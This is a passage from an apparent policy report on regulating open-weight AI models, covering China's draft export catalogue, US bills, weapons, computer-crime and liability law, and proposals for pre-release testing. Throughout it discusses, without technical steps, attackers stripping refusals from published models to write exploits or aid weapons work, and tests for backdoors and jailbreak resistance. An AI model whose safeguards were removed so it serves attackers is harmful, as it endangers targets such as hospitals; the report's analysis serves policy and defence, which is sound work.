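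Supporting American alternatives could reduce dependence on China, but it wouldn't make open-weight models less dangerous. If the government subsidised an American model with GLM-5.3's abilities and published its weights, attackers could remove its refusals too. The argument for subsidising one is that defenders would get a capable model from a company that American regulators can supervise. That benefit depends on what regulators require before release, and they currently require very little.

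Ion Stoica, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, argues in Hall's *China’s open AI models are testing America’s approach to AI safety* (2026) that restricting American developers is unlikely to stop attackers elsewhere from getting similar abilities. His argument is weaker if an American developer is about to publish a model with abilities that no foreign model has yet.

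### Bills before Congress

Congress was considering several bills that would change the federal rules. The bipartisan FRONTIER Act, introduced in the House, would create a civilian-led federal framework for the most advanced models. Representative Lori Trahan, one of its sponsors, argues that oversight should not be "buried inside the national security apparatus" (Nolan, 2026). In September 2025, Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which would require developers to take part in a federal testing programme before deploying the most advanced systems.

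Another bill would promote American open-source models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones. It was moving through Congress in September, according to The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026). The bill might change which models American companies choose, but its advice to users would not set conditions for publishing weights.

Any of these bills that has not become law by the time the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse. Supporters would then have to reintroduce it in a Congress controlled by Democrats, and would still need President Trump's signature or enough votes to override a veto.

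## How does China control the models its companies publish?

The open-weight models that are best at hacking come from Chinese companies, over which American and European regulators have little power. The Chinese government can intervene before these companies upload anything, but so far it has let them publish their strongest models. In October 2026 it proposed a ban on exporting AI technology that writes malicious code, but under the same proposal it would approve open-source releases almost automatically.

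In *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, Webster (2026) is certain that the government could stop a release through "legal or other means". Webster, who researches Chinese technology policy at Stanford University, infers that officials did not see DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 or Kimi K3 as an unacceptable risk.

### The draft export catalogue

China keeps a catalogue of technologies whose export it prohibits or restricts. When the Ministry of Commerce (商务部, 2025) revised the catalogue in July 2025, it explained that companies may not export prohibited technologies and need a licence to export restricted ones. They can export any other technology once they have registered the contract.

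On 16 October 2026 the Ministry of Commerce and the Ministry of Science and Technology proposed 40 new entries for China's catalogue of technologies prohibited or restricted from export, and invited comments until 15 November. According to the announcement, reproduced in 新华网's *两部门就修订中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录公开征求意见* (2026), 23 of the entries concern AI, 12 solar power and five biomedicine. The draft would prohibit the export of 14 of the technologies and restrict the export of 26.

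Two of the draft's AI entries deal directly with cyberattack. One would prohibit the export of AI technology for generating and mutating malicious code, and the other would restrict the export of technology for AI-assisted vulnerability discovery. According to 金融界's *商务部回应《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》拟增列人工智能等技术* (2026), the ministry justified the controls by saying that attackers could use the malicious-code technology against critical infrastructure, defence and core government systems, and that it could endanger China and the rest of the world if non-state groups obtained it.

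Treating the two technologies differently makes some sense, because defenders need to find flaws and have less use for code that changes its form to escape detection. But in its explanation, the ministry doesn't say how the entries apply to a general-purpose model such as GLM-5.3, which does ordinary programming as well as finding flaws and writing exploits. The ban covers most of China's best models if it applies to any model that can write malicious code, but misses GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3.1 Pro if it applies only to tools built for that purpose.

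The draft would also ban the export of techniques for genetically modifying pathogens or enhancing their traits by growing them repeatedly under chosen conditions, according to Yicai Global's *China Proposes Export Controls on 40 AI, Biomedicine, and Solar Techs* (2026). The ban could make these laboratory methods harder to obtain from a Chinese institute, but it would not limit the information a published model can provide.

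One part of the plan took effect at once, on 16 October. Until the revised catalogue takes effect, companies must register with the Ministry of Commerce before they export any technology on the draft list. This applies when a company transfers ownership abroad, licenses a technology for use abroad, or comes under foreign control. Companies judge for themselves whether their technology is on the list.

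### Size, rank and training data

The draft would restrict the core technology of a large model that meets any one of three conditions: at least 10^26 FLOP of training compute, at least two trillion parameters, or a place among the world's ten most capable models. Southern Window, a Chinese magazine, applied these conditions to current models in *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球* (2026). Kimi K3 and Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max exceed two trillion parameters. DeepSeek's V4-Pro has only 1.6 trillion, but the magazine puts it in the top ten.

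The compute threshold is the same as California's and can likewise miss efficiently trained models. GLM-5.3, with 753 billion parameters, is too small to be controlled on size alone. It would have to meet the compute or ranking condition, or count as vulnerability-discovery technology. The ranking condition could catch an efficient model, but the top ten varies by benchmark, and a model drops out when better ones appear, as under the EU's moving standard.

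An expert quoted in Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) says the draft export controls would prohibit exports of "core large models" and restrict exports of "important" ones. These terms classify models by their training data, not by how dangerous they are. Chinese law uses "core data" for the data that matter most to national security and the economy, and "important data" for a less sensitive category. The draft would ban exporting a model trained on core data, however weak the model, and restrict exporting one trained on important data. Neither rule would cover a model that learned to hack from public code.

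Much of the draft is about keeping valuable technology in Chinese hands, including chip design and the networks that connect large computing clusters. Southern Window links the draft to the case of Manus, an AI agent company that moved from China to Singapore in 2025 and agreed to sell itself to Meta for at least $2 billion. In April 2026, Chinese authorities ordered the parties to cancel the deal. A rule aimed at such sales has little bearing on an attacker who downloads a free model.

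### Does a first upload need a licence?

The announcement exempts technology that is already in the public domain through open-source release or academic papers. The weights of Kimi K3 and V4-Pro therefore stay outside the controls, whatever their size or rank. The exemption does not cover new weights, but the ministry lists open-sourcing AI technology among the exports that qualify for an automatic licence or similar measures. It says companies will generally be able to export as soon as they file.

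| How a restricted model reaches users abroad | Treatment in the draft |
|---|---|
| Users download weights that are already public | Outside the controls |
| The developer publishes weights for the first time | Automatic licence or similar measure |
| Users reach the model through an API, app or website | Not an export of the model |
| The developer installs the model on its own cloud abroad | May qualify for an automatic licence |
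| The developer installs the model on other computers abroad | Ordinary licence, in general |

The natural reading of the draft is that companies need a licence before they first upload a restricted model, and that the ministry would grant it as a formality. *中国限制或禁止出口AI、生物医药和光伏三领域共40项技术* (2026), from the Chinese business outlet Caixin (财新网), gives the same reading: models that companies have already open-sourced are exempt, and future releases can get automatic licences.

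It is less clear whether the interim registration rule covers uploads. A public licence such as MIT lets people abroad use Chinese technology, which fits one of the cases listed in the rule. But companies must also give details of the recipient, the destination and the expected price, and a free upload has no single recipient and no price.

At least two developers seem to have registered anyway. Yuyuan Tantian, a commentary account linked to the state broadcaster CCTV, wrote in *“中国AI禁令”是怎么回事* (2026) that since the announcement, DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered and completed open-source releases and overseas licensing. Stan (2026), in *DeepSeek and MiniMax cleared to take AI models abroad, state media says*, quotes an English version that says the companies "obtained" these rights, which sounds more like official permission than the Chinese wording does. Neither company had replied to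 Reuters when Stan wrote, so state-linked media are the only source for this account.

The automatic licence creates much the same anomaly as the American exclusion for published technology. A Chinese company needs an ordinary licence to install a restricted model for one foreign customer, but gets an automatic one if it gives the weights to everyone. The automatic licence could even cover vulnerability-discovery technology, which the draft restricts but does not prohibit. It presumably would not cover malicious-code technology, because the draft prohibits exporting it and companies cannot get a licence for a prohibited export.

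Still, a Chinese developer would have to file before publishing a restricted model, whereas the American exclusion lets a developer upload weights without telling anyone. A filing would give officials a chance to intervene while the weights were still private. The ministry also says it will keep adjusting the catalogue, so it could later replace the automatic licence with a real review.

Neither the announcement nor the ministry's explanation makes the automatic licence depend on a safety test or on safeguards that resist removal. The controls apply only to transfers from China to other countries. Someone in Europe who removes the refusals from a downloaded copy of Kimi K3 exports nothing from China, and someone in China who did the same could argue that the model was already public.

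### Domestic rules for services

China's main rules on generative AI, the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, have applied since August 2023. They cover services offered to the public in mainland China, but not research and development that stays out of public use. Providers whose services could influence public opinion must carry out a security assessment and file details of their algorithms with the authorities. Providers that find users breaking the law must act, for example by restricting or suspending the service.

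These duties are compulsory service safeguards, and they depend on someone running the model for others. Posting a model on Hugging Face for foreign developers may not count as a service to the Chinese public. DeepSeek and Moonshot also run chat services in China, which must comply, but the duties don't cover a hacker who runs a downloaded copy.

Webster notes that China's rules for hosted services are particularly well developed on political censorship and monitoring. The broader framework also covers training data and later stages of training, which affect the weights themselves. This may let officials require built-in safeguards, such as filtered biology data, without banning publication. But a model that avoids politically sensitive answers can still write an exploit, so compliance with existing content rules is not evidence that a model is protected against weapons misuse.

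### Why Beijing supports open weights

One reason for publishing weights is a shortage of computing power. *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* (Cheung and Wang, 2026) reports that DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told investors in May 2026 that China had only 5% of America's computing power, which put it two years behind. Publishing weights lets developers around the world improve Chinese models at their own expense. It also lets Chinese chipmakers adapt their products to those models, which helps them compete with Nvidia.

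Open weights also bring China influence abroad. Hugging Face hosts more than 100,000 modified versions of Alibaba's Qwen models, and Singapore's national AI programme built one of its own models on Qwen. In July, 29 countries signed up as founding members of the World AI Cooperation Organization, a Shanghai-based body meant to help developing countries use AI. Zhang Huibin, a Chinese law professor, argues that countries that adopt Chinese models will also come to accept Chinese technical standards. An essay in Lawfare compares the strategy to China's earlier sale of subsidised telecoms equipment, which left some buyers dependent on the supplier.

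In China, government agencies, banks and the armed forces can run an open-weight model offline on secret data, and no foreign company can cut them off. Developers also have commercial reasons to release open weights. Li Zixuan, a product director at Z.ai, said that a Chinese company has to be open to enter the American market, because "people just don't accept your API".

A senior engineer at Z.ai told Cheung and Wang that publishing models hardly affects China's security, because few people have the hardware to threaten China with them, and the United States, which has the hardware, already has better models. This argument is reasonable for threats from rival states but weak for crime, since criminals can rent hardware. It also leaves out potential targets in other countries, such as hospitals.

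### The July meetings and the scholars' proposals

Officials considered much stricter controls in the summer. Reuters reported on 7 July that the Ministry of Commerce had met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss limiting foreign access to China's most advanced models. The talks also covered unreleased models, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). CNAS, an American security think tank, reports in *Can China Keep Its AI Open?* (2026) that the options went as far as barring public release. Cheung and Wang add that officials raised the idea of treating leaks or theft of AI technology as a national security offence.

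The talks did not stop the next big release. Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on 16 July and published the weights on 27 July, a day early. Between those dates, President Xi Jinping told the World AI Conference in Shanghai that countries must encourage open source, and in the same speech called for AI to remain secure and controllable.

Chinese scholars have suggested ways to combine these aims. In May, at a meeting organised by the Supreme People's Court's intellectual property court, Chen Bing of Nankai University proposed three tiers:

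1. Developers of basic, general-purpose technology would only have to file with a regulator before open-sourcing it.
2. Strategic and frontier technology would face substantive export controls and a security assessment.
3. Developers would in principle keep core national security technology closed, or open it only within a strictly controlled group.

The October draft is more lenient towards powerful models than Chen's plan. Chen would require a security assessment for a frontier model, whereas the draft offers the model's developer an automatic licence. The two are more similar on prohibited technology, although the draft defines much of that category by training data and intended use.

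Huang Li, another Chinese scholar, wants the government to keep a list of models that nobody may publish. It would include any model whose weights could help someone work out how to make the components of biological or chemical weapons, or find vulnerabilities in computer systems. Of the Chinese proposals, this one deals most directly with weaponisable capabilities. But it doesn't specify how much a model must help, so read literally, it would bar GLM-5.3 and almost any strong programming model. A workable version would need a threshold, such as success on a simulated network or a clear advantage over models already available.

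### Is Beijing moving towards restriction?

In August, Cheung and Wang wrote that Beijing was converging on a tiered approach, in which companies would release basic models freely, submit frontier models to a security review and keep the most sensitive ones in China. They acknowledged that this was still a discussion among scholars and state media, not legislation. Two months later, the draft catalogue gave the idea partial legal form. In an October commentary, Vivek Chilukuri of CNAS wrote that Beijing might be moving away from its long support for open weights.

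Yuyuan Tantian argues the opposite, that the catalogue marks boundaries and leaves most AI technology free to export. It also reports that officials began drafting in the first half of 2026 and took many of the companies' concerns into account. As a state-linked outlet, it has reason to reassure foreign customers, but the automatic licence supports its account.

Webster warned in August against assuming that a clampdown was coming. Observers had predicted one since DeepSeek's success in January 2025, but the releases continued. Webster doubts that fear of dissidents using open models would lead Beijing to restrict them, because online communication in China is already heavily monitored. A cyberattack on Chinese systems, or a demonstration that a model could help create a pathogen, seems more likely to do so. Even then, officials could require filtered training data or stronger refusals and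 still allow publication.

Chinese officials may also think they have time. If leading American models are months ahead, new dangers should appear in those models first, and Beijing could block a release before Chinese models reached the same level. That plan depends on officials recognising a danger before a company publishes the weights. Webster asked whether they would accept the open release of a model as capable as Anthropic's Mythos. The release of Kimi K3.1 Pro suggests that they would accept one that capable at attacking networks, but not necessarily one that capable at writing exploits, a skill Moonshot had reduced.

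Companies may also hold models back on their own, as Z.ai briefly did with GLM-5.3 for safety reasons. Alibaba offered the most powerful version of Qwen 3.6 only through its API. Webster thinks this was probably a business decision, since Alibaba sells cloud services. Alibaba resumed publishing its top models with Qwen 3.8. A fall in Chinese open releases would therefore not prove that Beijing had ordered it.

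## Do weapons, computer-crime and liability laws cover a published model?

A hacker who uses an altered model to break into a hospital's network commits a crime in the United States, Britain, the EU and China, and prosecutors can charge them without a law about AI. The developer who published the original weights for general use has usually committed no crime, because the relevant offences require intent or knowledge that the developer lacks. Whether the person who removed the model's refusals is guilty depends largely on what they knew about their users and how they promoted the altered copy.

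### The weapons treaties and Resolution 1540

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bars member states from developing, producing or keeping biological agents and toxins in types or quantities that have no peaceful justification. A laboratory may therefore grow a dangerous microbe to make a vaccine, but not to make a weapon. The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 applies a similar test to toxic chemicals. Both treaties oblige states to impose the ban on people in their territory, and the chemical treaty also requires criminal penalties.

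Neither treaty mentions software. Model weights are not a microbe, a toxin or a device for spreading one, so a government that lets a company publish a general-purpose model does not breach the main bans. Both treaties also forbid states to help others acquire such weapons, and a government that supplied another country's weapons programme with a model trained for the purpose would probably break that rule. The biological treaty also gives some support to openness, because its members commit to exchanging scientific information for peaceful purposes as fully as possible.

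The treaties were written mainly for governments. UN Security Council Resolution 1540, adopted in 2004, addresses terrorists and other non-state groups, and it binds every UN member. States must prohibit such groups from making, acquiring or using nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, and must prohibit others from assisting or financing them. They must also control "related materials", which include technology only if a treaty, a multilateral arrangement or a national control list covers it. The main export-control lists have no general entry for AI weights, so a state can comply with the resolution while its companies publish models freely. If the lists included weights, governments could argue more strongly that every state, including China, must control them.

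### Microbes, manuals and intent

The United States implements the biological weapons treaty mainly through section 175 of its federal criminal code. The U.S. Code's *Prohibitions with respect to biological weapons* (2013 edition) sets a maximum sentence of life in prison for anyone who knowingly develops, acquires or possesses a biological agent, toxin or delivery system "for use as a weapon". The section also covers attempts and conspiracies, so an attacker who uses a model to plan a weapon and starts gathering materials can go to prison before anyone is hurt.

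The section also covers anyone who knowingly helps a foreign state or an organisation do these things. A modifier who trained a model for a terrorist group's laboratory would be guilty, but a developer who didn't know the group had downloaded its weights would not.

American law is stricter about physical materials. Under *Title 18* of the U.S. Code, it is a crime to transfer certain dangerous agents to someone the sender has "reasonable cause to believe" is not registered to hold them, even if the sender doesn't know it. Producing the smallpox virus without the health department's authority is a crime whatever the purpose, with a minimum sentence of 25 years. The legal definition of the virus includes derivatives that share more than 85% of its gene sequence, so the law could apply to someone who rebuilt most of the virus with a biological model's help, though they would not have to register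 to download the model.

Section 842(p) of the same code deals with information. Within hours of the 1995 Oklahoma City bombing, someone had posted a recipe for a similar bomb online, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Bomb-Making Online* (2003). Congress took until 1999 to pass a law against such instructions, partly because of concerns about free speech. It is now a crime to distribute information about making or using explosives or weapons of mass destruction, including chemical and biological ones, if either of two conditions is met:

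- The distributor intends someone to use the information in a federal crime of violence.
- The distributor knows that the person receiving it intends to use it that way.

The maximum sentence is 20 years. The knowledge condition is hard to apply to a public upload, because the uploader doesn't know who will download the file. A draft that the Senate approved in 1995 dealt only with explosives, but its knowledge condition was broader. It covered anyone who knew that the information would be used in a crime, even if they didn't know a particular recipient's plans. Under similar wording, a prosecutor could argue that someone who gives an uncensored model to thousands of strangers knows that some of them will misuse it.

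A public posting can meet the intent condition. In 2003 Sherman Austin, who ran an anarchist website that carried bomb-making instructions, was sentenced to a year in prison after pleading guilty under section 842(p). Someone who modified a model and advertised it as a guide to attacking people with nerve agent would run the same risk, because the advertisement would be evidence of intent.

The modifier could still argue that a weights file is not "information" about weapons. Rozenshtein's argument in Lawfare that weights are closer to machine instructions than to speech would help, because it makes the file harder to treat as a manual. The defence would be weaker if the modifier posted sample answers or ran the model for others, since the answers are plainly information. Section 842(p) does not cover exploits.

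A separate law, the Atomic Energy Act, restricts nuclear weapons data even if a private person worked it out independently. *AI “Born Secret”?*, from Princeton's technology policy centre (CITP), argues that a model's instructions for a nuclear bomb could break this law even if the model had pieced them together from public sources. The criminal penalties require intent to harm the United States or help a foreign country, or at least reason to believe the data will do so. Prosecutors could prove reason to believe more easily than intent, but no court appears to have applied the law to a model.

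### When a publisher becomes an accomplice

Prosecutors could also charge a developer or modifier as an accomplice to the user's crime. Just Security's *Artificial Guilt?* explains that US law typically requires proof that an accomplice acted with the purpose of helping the crime succeed, so knowing that some customers are criminals is not enough.

The essay contrasts two prosecutions. Managers of Backpage, a classified advertising site, edited prostitution advertisements to disguise them and coached advertisers on getting past the site's moderation. Two managers pleaded guilty and three others were convicted at trial. In 2014 prosecutors charged FedEx with shipping drugs for illegal online pharmacies despite repeated official warnings. FedEx had given the pharmacies the same service as its other customers, and prosecutors dropped the case four days into the trial.

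A developer such as OpenAI or Z.ai, which offers everyone the same file, is much more like FedEx. Someone who trains a copy of the model to write ransomware, promotes it on a criminal forum and helps buyers avoid detection is more like Backpage. Removing a model's refusals does not by itself show criminal purpose, since researchers and security teams do it too.

The Supreme Court has been similarly cautious in civil cases. In 2023 it rejected a claim that Twitter had aided a terrorist attack by letting Islamic State use its ordinary services. In 2025 it rejected Mexico's claim that American gunmakers had aided traffickers by continuing to supply dealers who sold to them.

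Some crimes require only recklessness, which means consciously ignoring a serious risk. Indiana prosecutors charged Ford with reckless homicide after a fuel-tank fire in one of its Pintos killed three people. They argued that executives had known about the design flaw, but the jury acquitted the company. A developer would be in a similar position if it published a model's weights after its own tests showed that an altered version could help a novice make a pathogen. Prosecutors would also have to connect the release to an attack that other people chose to carry out.

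*Unsettled Law* (2024) suggests that the need to prove intent could leave developers effectively immune from almost all criminal liability. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) adds that jailbreaking strengthens a developer's defence, because a jailbroken model acts outside the safety instructions the developer intended. That is a good argument against a charge that requires intent, but it is less persuasive against a charge of recklessness if the developer knew that anyone could remove the model's refusals in minutes.

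Florida is testing these limits in a case involving a closed model. *Florida Weighs Criminal Liability for Developers* (Ramsden and Loring, 2026) describes the state's criminal investigation of OpenAI over a fatal shooting at Florida State University in April 2025. The attorney general alleges that the suspect repeatedly asked ChatGPT about weapons, and about when and where the campus would be busiest. Investigators have demanded OpenAI's policies on users' threats and on reporting possible crimes to the police. An open-weight developer has no record of what people ask their own copies of its model, so publishing weights removes a source of evidence that could make the developer liable. A prosecutor would have to rely on what the developer knew before publication or learned from others.

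### Supplying tools for hacking

The laws on hacking tools differ more than the laws on hacking itself.

| Jurisdiction | What the law covers | State of mind required |
|---|---|---|
| United States | No general offence of supplying hacking programs, so prosecutors rely on aiding and abetting or conspiracy | Purpose of helping a crime, or agreement to commit one |
| United Kingdom | Making, adapting, supplying or obtaining an "article", including electronic data | Intent that someone use it for hacking, or, for a supplier, belief that this is likely |
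| European Union | Making or distributing a program designed or adapted primarily for computer attacks | Intent that someone use it for an attack |

American prosecutors have won convictions against people who made tools used in attacks but did not carry out the attacks themselves. Taylor Huddleston wrote NanoCore, a program for controlling other people's computers remotely, and sold it on a hacking forum. He had presented it as a cheap tool for system administrators, but he pleaded guilty to aiding and abetting computer intrusions and was sentenced to 33 months in prison in 2018. Someone who sold an altered model in the same way could face the same charge.

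The British offence, in section 3A of the Computer Misuse Act 1990, is the broadest of the three. It covers electronic data, which includes model weights, and a supplier can commit it just by supplying them in the belief that someone is likely to use them for hacking. Read literally, the offence could cover a developer who expects even one of several hundred thousand users to attack someone, and OpenAI's launch warning about gpt-oss comes close to stating that expectation.

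Prosecutors are unlikely to read it that way. Under their guidance, they should consider whether the supplier made the tool mainly for crime, whether it is available through legitimate channels and how widely people use it lawfully. These factors favour suppliers of general-purpose models such as GLM-5.3. They would give little protection to someone who made a copy and advertised it for writing malware, but the maximum sentence is only two years. The section also applies to anyone who obtains a tool intending to hack with it, so the person in the hospital case could be guilty as soon as they download the altered copy.

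Article 7 of the EU's 2013 directive on attacks against information systems covers programs designed or adapted primarily to commit such offences, which excludes most general-purpose models. Removing a model's refusals doesn't make hacking its main purpose, but extensive training on malware might. Member states can go further than the directive, though courts may still protect dual-use tools. In 2009 Germany's Federal Constitutional Court interpreted the country's offence to cover only programs made for crime, not security tools that could be misused.

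### A British offence aimed at the model

The UK has passed a law against one kind of harmful model. Section 72 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* makes it an offence to "make or adapt a thing for use for creating" child sexual abuse images, or for helping to create them. It also bans possessing, supplying or offering to supply such a thing. A "thing" can be a program, electronic information or a service, so the term clearly covers model weights. Prosecutors don't have to show that anyone used the model to make an image. The maximum sentence is five years.

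Someone accused of possession or supply has a defence if they prove that they didn't know, and had no reason to suspect, what the model was. A website that stores users' files is not guilty if it didn't know about the model when the user uploaded it and removes it promptly after finding out. As of 25 August 2026, the official online text of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* marked section 72 as not yet in force.

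The UK government's factsheet on the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* says the offence "will not criminalise AI developers". It targets offenders who optimise existing models, for example by training them on abuse images or on the likeness of a particular child. A note in the UK Parliament's *Crime and Policing Bill* papers points out that general-purpose models can also produce abuse images. The note supported an amendment that would require providers of other generative AI services to assess the risk.

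Exploits, unlike these images, have lawful uses, so a similar ban on possessing models adapted to write exploits would criminalise many security professionals unless it had broad exemptions.

Section 99 of the same Act, the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, is a better starting point for dual-use models. It has been in force since 29 June 2026 and covers people who make, adapt or supply generators of fake intimate images, but the Act does not ban possessing these generators. The test is whether a reasonable person would think the defendant made or supplied the generator to create such images. Defendants have a defence if they took all reasonable steps to prevent people from making images without the depicted person's consent. Consent matters in hacking too, because a security test is lawful if the network's owner has agreed to it.

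If Parliament extended this approach to hacking, someone who marketed a model as a malware writer could not avoid liability by claiming to have had no criminal intent. It would be hard to decide what counts as reasonable steps for a file that anyone can alter. A developer could point to safety testing and built-in safeguards, but someone who stripped out the model's refusals and posted the copy for everyone would have little evidence of reasonable steps. A researcher who shared the same copy with identified colleagues would have a much better defence.

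The approach would be easier to apply to a model specially trained to design dangerous pathogens. Few people have a legitimate need for one, and most of them work for institutions that a regulator could license.

### Product liability in the EU

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive lets people claim compensation for harm from a defective product without proving that anyone was careless. It treats software, including AI systems, as a product. Member states must write the directive into national law by 9 December 2026, and the new rules apply only to products placed on the market after that date, so they probably won't cover model weights published earlier.

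The directive excludes free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. A hobbyist who gives away an altered model is therefore exempt, but a company isn't exempt merely because the download is free. The explanatory text treats supply as commercial if the supplier receives money in exchange, or personal data that it uses for more than improving security or compatibility. Z.ai charges nothing for its weights but benefits when they attract customers to its paid services, and it is unclear whether that makes the release commercial. If a company builds a non-commercial open-source model into a product it sells, victims can claim against that company.

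A business that substantially modifies a product and puts it back on the market becomes liable as its manufacturer. *The Open-Weight Paradox* relies on the directive to assign product liability to people who deploy modified models, but accepts that liability rules do not address non-commercial misuse. A company that sells access to an uncensored model could be liable, while an anonymous person who uploads the same model for free would probably be exempt.

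The directive would not help the hospital even against a commercial developer, because only individuals can claim, mainly for death, injury, and damage to property or data that they don't use solely for work. A patient harmed because the hospital's systems were down could sue, but would have to show that the model was less safe than people are entitled to expect. The developer could reply that the model worked as designed and that a criminal misused it.

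Courts must consider a product's foreseeable uses. If they find a defect, the manufacturer remains fully liable even if someone else's act contributed to the harm. The patient's claim would therefore depend on whether a court regards easily removable refusals as a defect in a model that is good at hacking.

### Negligence in the United States

In an American negligence case, victims must show that the defendant owed them a duty of reasonable care, breached that duty and thereby caused their harm. A court can still find the defendant liable when someone else's crime led to the harm, if the danger of that crime is what made the defendant's conduct careless.

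Courts hesitate to impose a duty towards the general public. In *Hamilton v. Beretta* (2001), New York's highest court held that gunmakers owed no duty of care in their marketing and distribution to people shot with illegally obtained handguns. The court found the connection between gunmakers and victims too remote and the number of possible claimants too large. An open-weight developer would make the same argument. A victim could answer that a gunmaker cannot make a gun that harms only attackers, whereas a developer can keep dangerous biology out of a model's training data and leave most of its uses intact. That answer is weaker for hacking, where harmful and useful skills are hard to separate. Congress protected gunmakers from many lawsuits in 2005, but AI developers have no equivalent protection.

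Developers may also have a defence if someone altered the model. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* points out that people who sue over a defective product must prove that nobody substantially altered it after it went on sale. In *Robinson v. Reed-Prentice* (1980), New York's highest court held that the manufacturer of a moulding machine was not liable for a worker's injury because the employer had cut a hole in the machine's safety gate. In *Lopez v. Precision Papers* (1986), the same court allowed a claim over a forklift to go to trial because the manufacturer might have designed it to be used without its removable overhead guard. In many other states, manufacturers can be liable for alterations they should have foreseen.

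A published model's refusals resemble the forklift's guard more than the machine's gate, because they are easy to remove, developers know that people remove them, and the Apache licence permits everyone to do so. If a developer tested the model without its refusals, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss, reassuring results would be good evidence of reasonable care. If the results were alarming and the developer published anyway, they would support a victim's case against the developer.

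Since January 2026, California law has barred people who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in their defence that the system caused the harm autonomously. They can still argue that an attacker caused it.

The hospital would also have to find out which model the attacker used. In negligence cases, American courts often refuse compensation for purely financial losses. If the hospital sued the site that hosted the altered copy, the site would probably invoke Section 230, the federal law that protects websites from most civil claims over material that others upload.

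### Cases involving open-weight models

No court appears to have decided whether the developer of an open-weight model is liable when someone uses it for a cyberattack or a weapons crime. The nearest cases involve Stable Diffusion, an open-weight image generator. In May 2024, US prosecutors charged Steven Anderegg, a Wisconsin man, with using it to produce obscene images of children. They charged him under existing obscenity law and did not charge the model's developer.

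In November 2025, the High Court in London ruled in *Getty Images v. Stability AI* that an "article" in copyright law can be intangible, but that Stable Diffusion's weights were not an infringing copy of Getty's photographs because the weights did not store them. The ruling does not bind American courts or decide how weapons laws apply. But a modifier charged under section 842(p) could similarly argue that the weights contain no stored weapon recipe and so are not information about making a weapon. A prosecutor could answer that the section covers distribution "by any means", and that the model produces the recipe when someone asks.

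## Should dangerous models be tested or barred before publication?

Computer-crime and liability laws mostly apply after someone has done harm, when nobody can recall the weights. Several proposals would instead require tests before a developer publishes a model, and some would let a government stop the release. For open-weight models, the value of such tests depends mainly on whether testers examine the model as the developer plans to publish it or first alter it for harmful use.

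### Who would test, and what would happen if a model failed

MacCarthy, who teaches technology policy at Georgetown University, wants the US government to put open and closed models through the same safety review, and wants Congress to make the review mandatory. The government would ban any model that failed. MacCarthy argues that companies should reduce foreseeable risks regardless of their "separate business decision" about whether to publish the weights. The proposal leaves open how capable a model must be to need a review, and which agency would decide.

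Just Security's *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models* would also make entry to the American market depend on tests covering cybersecurity, biological weapons and loss of human control. It lists several candidates to run the tests. Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of DeepMind, has suggested an industry body modelled on the one that regulates American stockbrokers. The proposed Great American AI Act would have CAISI run a network of vetted auditors. The essay suggests a neutral international agency might be best, if governments would accept its results.

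Anthropic's Advanced AI Framework (2026) sets out a more detailed plan. It would cover developers that train models with more than 10^25 FLOP and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research and development. These developers would have to test their models for four risks, including biological weapons and offensive hacking, and hire an independent evaluator to review their conclusions. If a model still posed a significant risk of catastrophe, a government agency might fine the developer, bar it from deploying further models or, in extreme cases, order it to restrict a model already in use.

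That sequence suits closed models. But the plan does not require developers to wait for the evaluator before releasing a model, and an order to restrict the weights would come too late once they were published. In a July statement on open-weight models, Anthropic called for mandatory tests "before release", which would fix this timing problem. Regular testing has the same weakness. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) reports that Anthropic backed a version of a Massachusetts bill that required independent tests every six months. After a bad result, a developer could change a closed model, but not the copies of an open one that others had already downloaded.

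CNAS's *Test, Standardize, Restrict* (2026) deals with Chinese models, which American agencies usually cannot examine until they are public. It proposes that CAISI test each model within days of release and publish the results. CAISI's parent agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology, would develop standards from such tests. The Commerce Department could then bar American companies from hosting certain models, under the powers it used against Kaspersky's antivirus software in 2024. Testing and publishing this quickly would require political will as well as money. According to the full CNAS essay in Just Security, CAISI tested DeepSeek-R1 within a week of its release, but the Commerce Department's leaders left the results unpublished for months.

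The CNAS plan would do more to protect American users from flawed software than to protect anyone from attackers. The proposed standards would test models for hidden backdoors, resistance to jailbreaks and hijacking, and alignment with a foreign adversary's ideology. A model could do well on all these tests and still write exploits once someone had removed its refusals.

Özcan and colleagues, writing for the Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, want developers to open models only as far as they can demonstrate safety. Government AI safety institutes would set the thresholds, with help from specialists in fields such as biology and chemistry. Developers could publish most models, though some might never be safe to publish. They would offer riskier models only to vetted researchers, much as the UK Biobank does with health data. Researchers could also use a model in a controlled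 environment without receiving its weights.

Özcan and colleagues base their case for common thresholds partly on a 2025 episode. Anthropic warned that its closed model Claude Opus 4 might help people make weapons, while DeepSeek published the weights of an updated R1 that scored higher on general benchmarks. Özcan and colleagues acknowledge that those benchmarks do not match Anthropic's undisclosed risk measures. The comparison therefore shows that each company was applying its own standard, but not that R1 was equally dangerous.

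Tse and colleagues leave the decision with the developer and sort models into green, yellow and red zones. A developer can publish a green model because even its altered versions pose an acceptable risk. Yellow models need restricted or gradual release, and red ones stay private until the developer has reassessed them.

| Proposal | Which models | Who decides | If a model fails |
|---|---|---|---|
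| MacCarthy | Highly capable models, open or closed, from any country | The US government | Ban |
| Anthropic | Models from large developers, above 10^25 FLOP | An agency, drawing on independent evaluators | Fines, or a bar on further releases |
| CNAS | Chinese models, soon after release | CAISI tests and the Commerce Department restricts | American companies may not host it |
| Özcan and colleagues | The most advanced open-weight models | Developers, using safety institutes' thresholds | Vetted access, or no publication |
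| Tse and colleagues | Open-weight models near the frontier | The developer | Gradual release, or suspension |

### Testing the model an attacker would have

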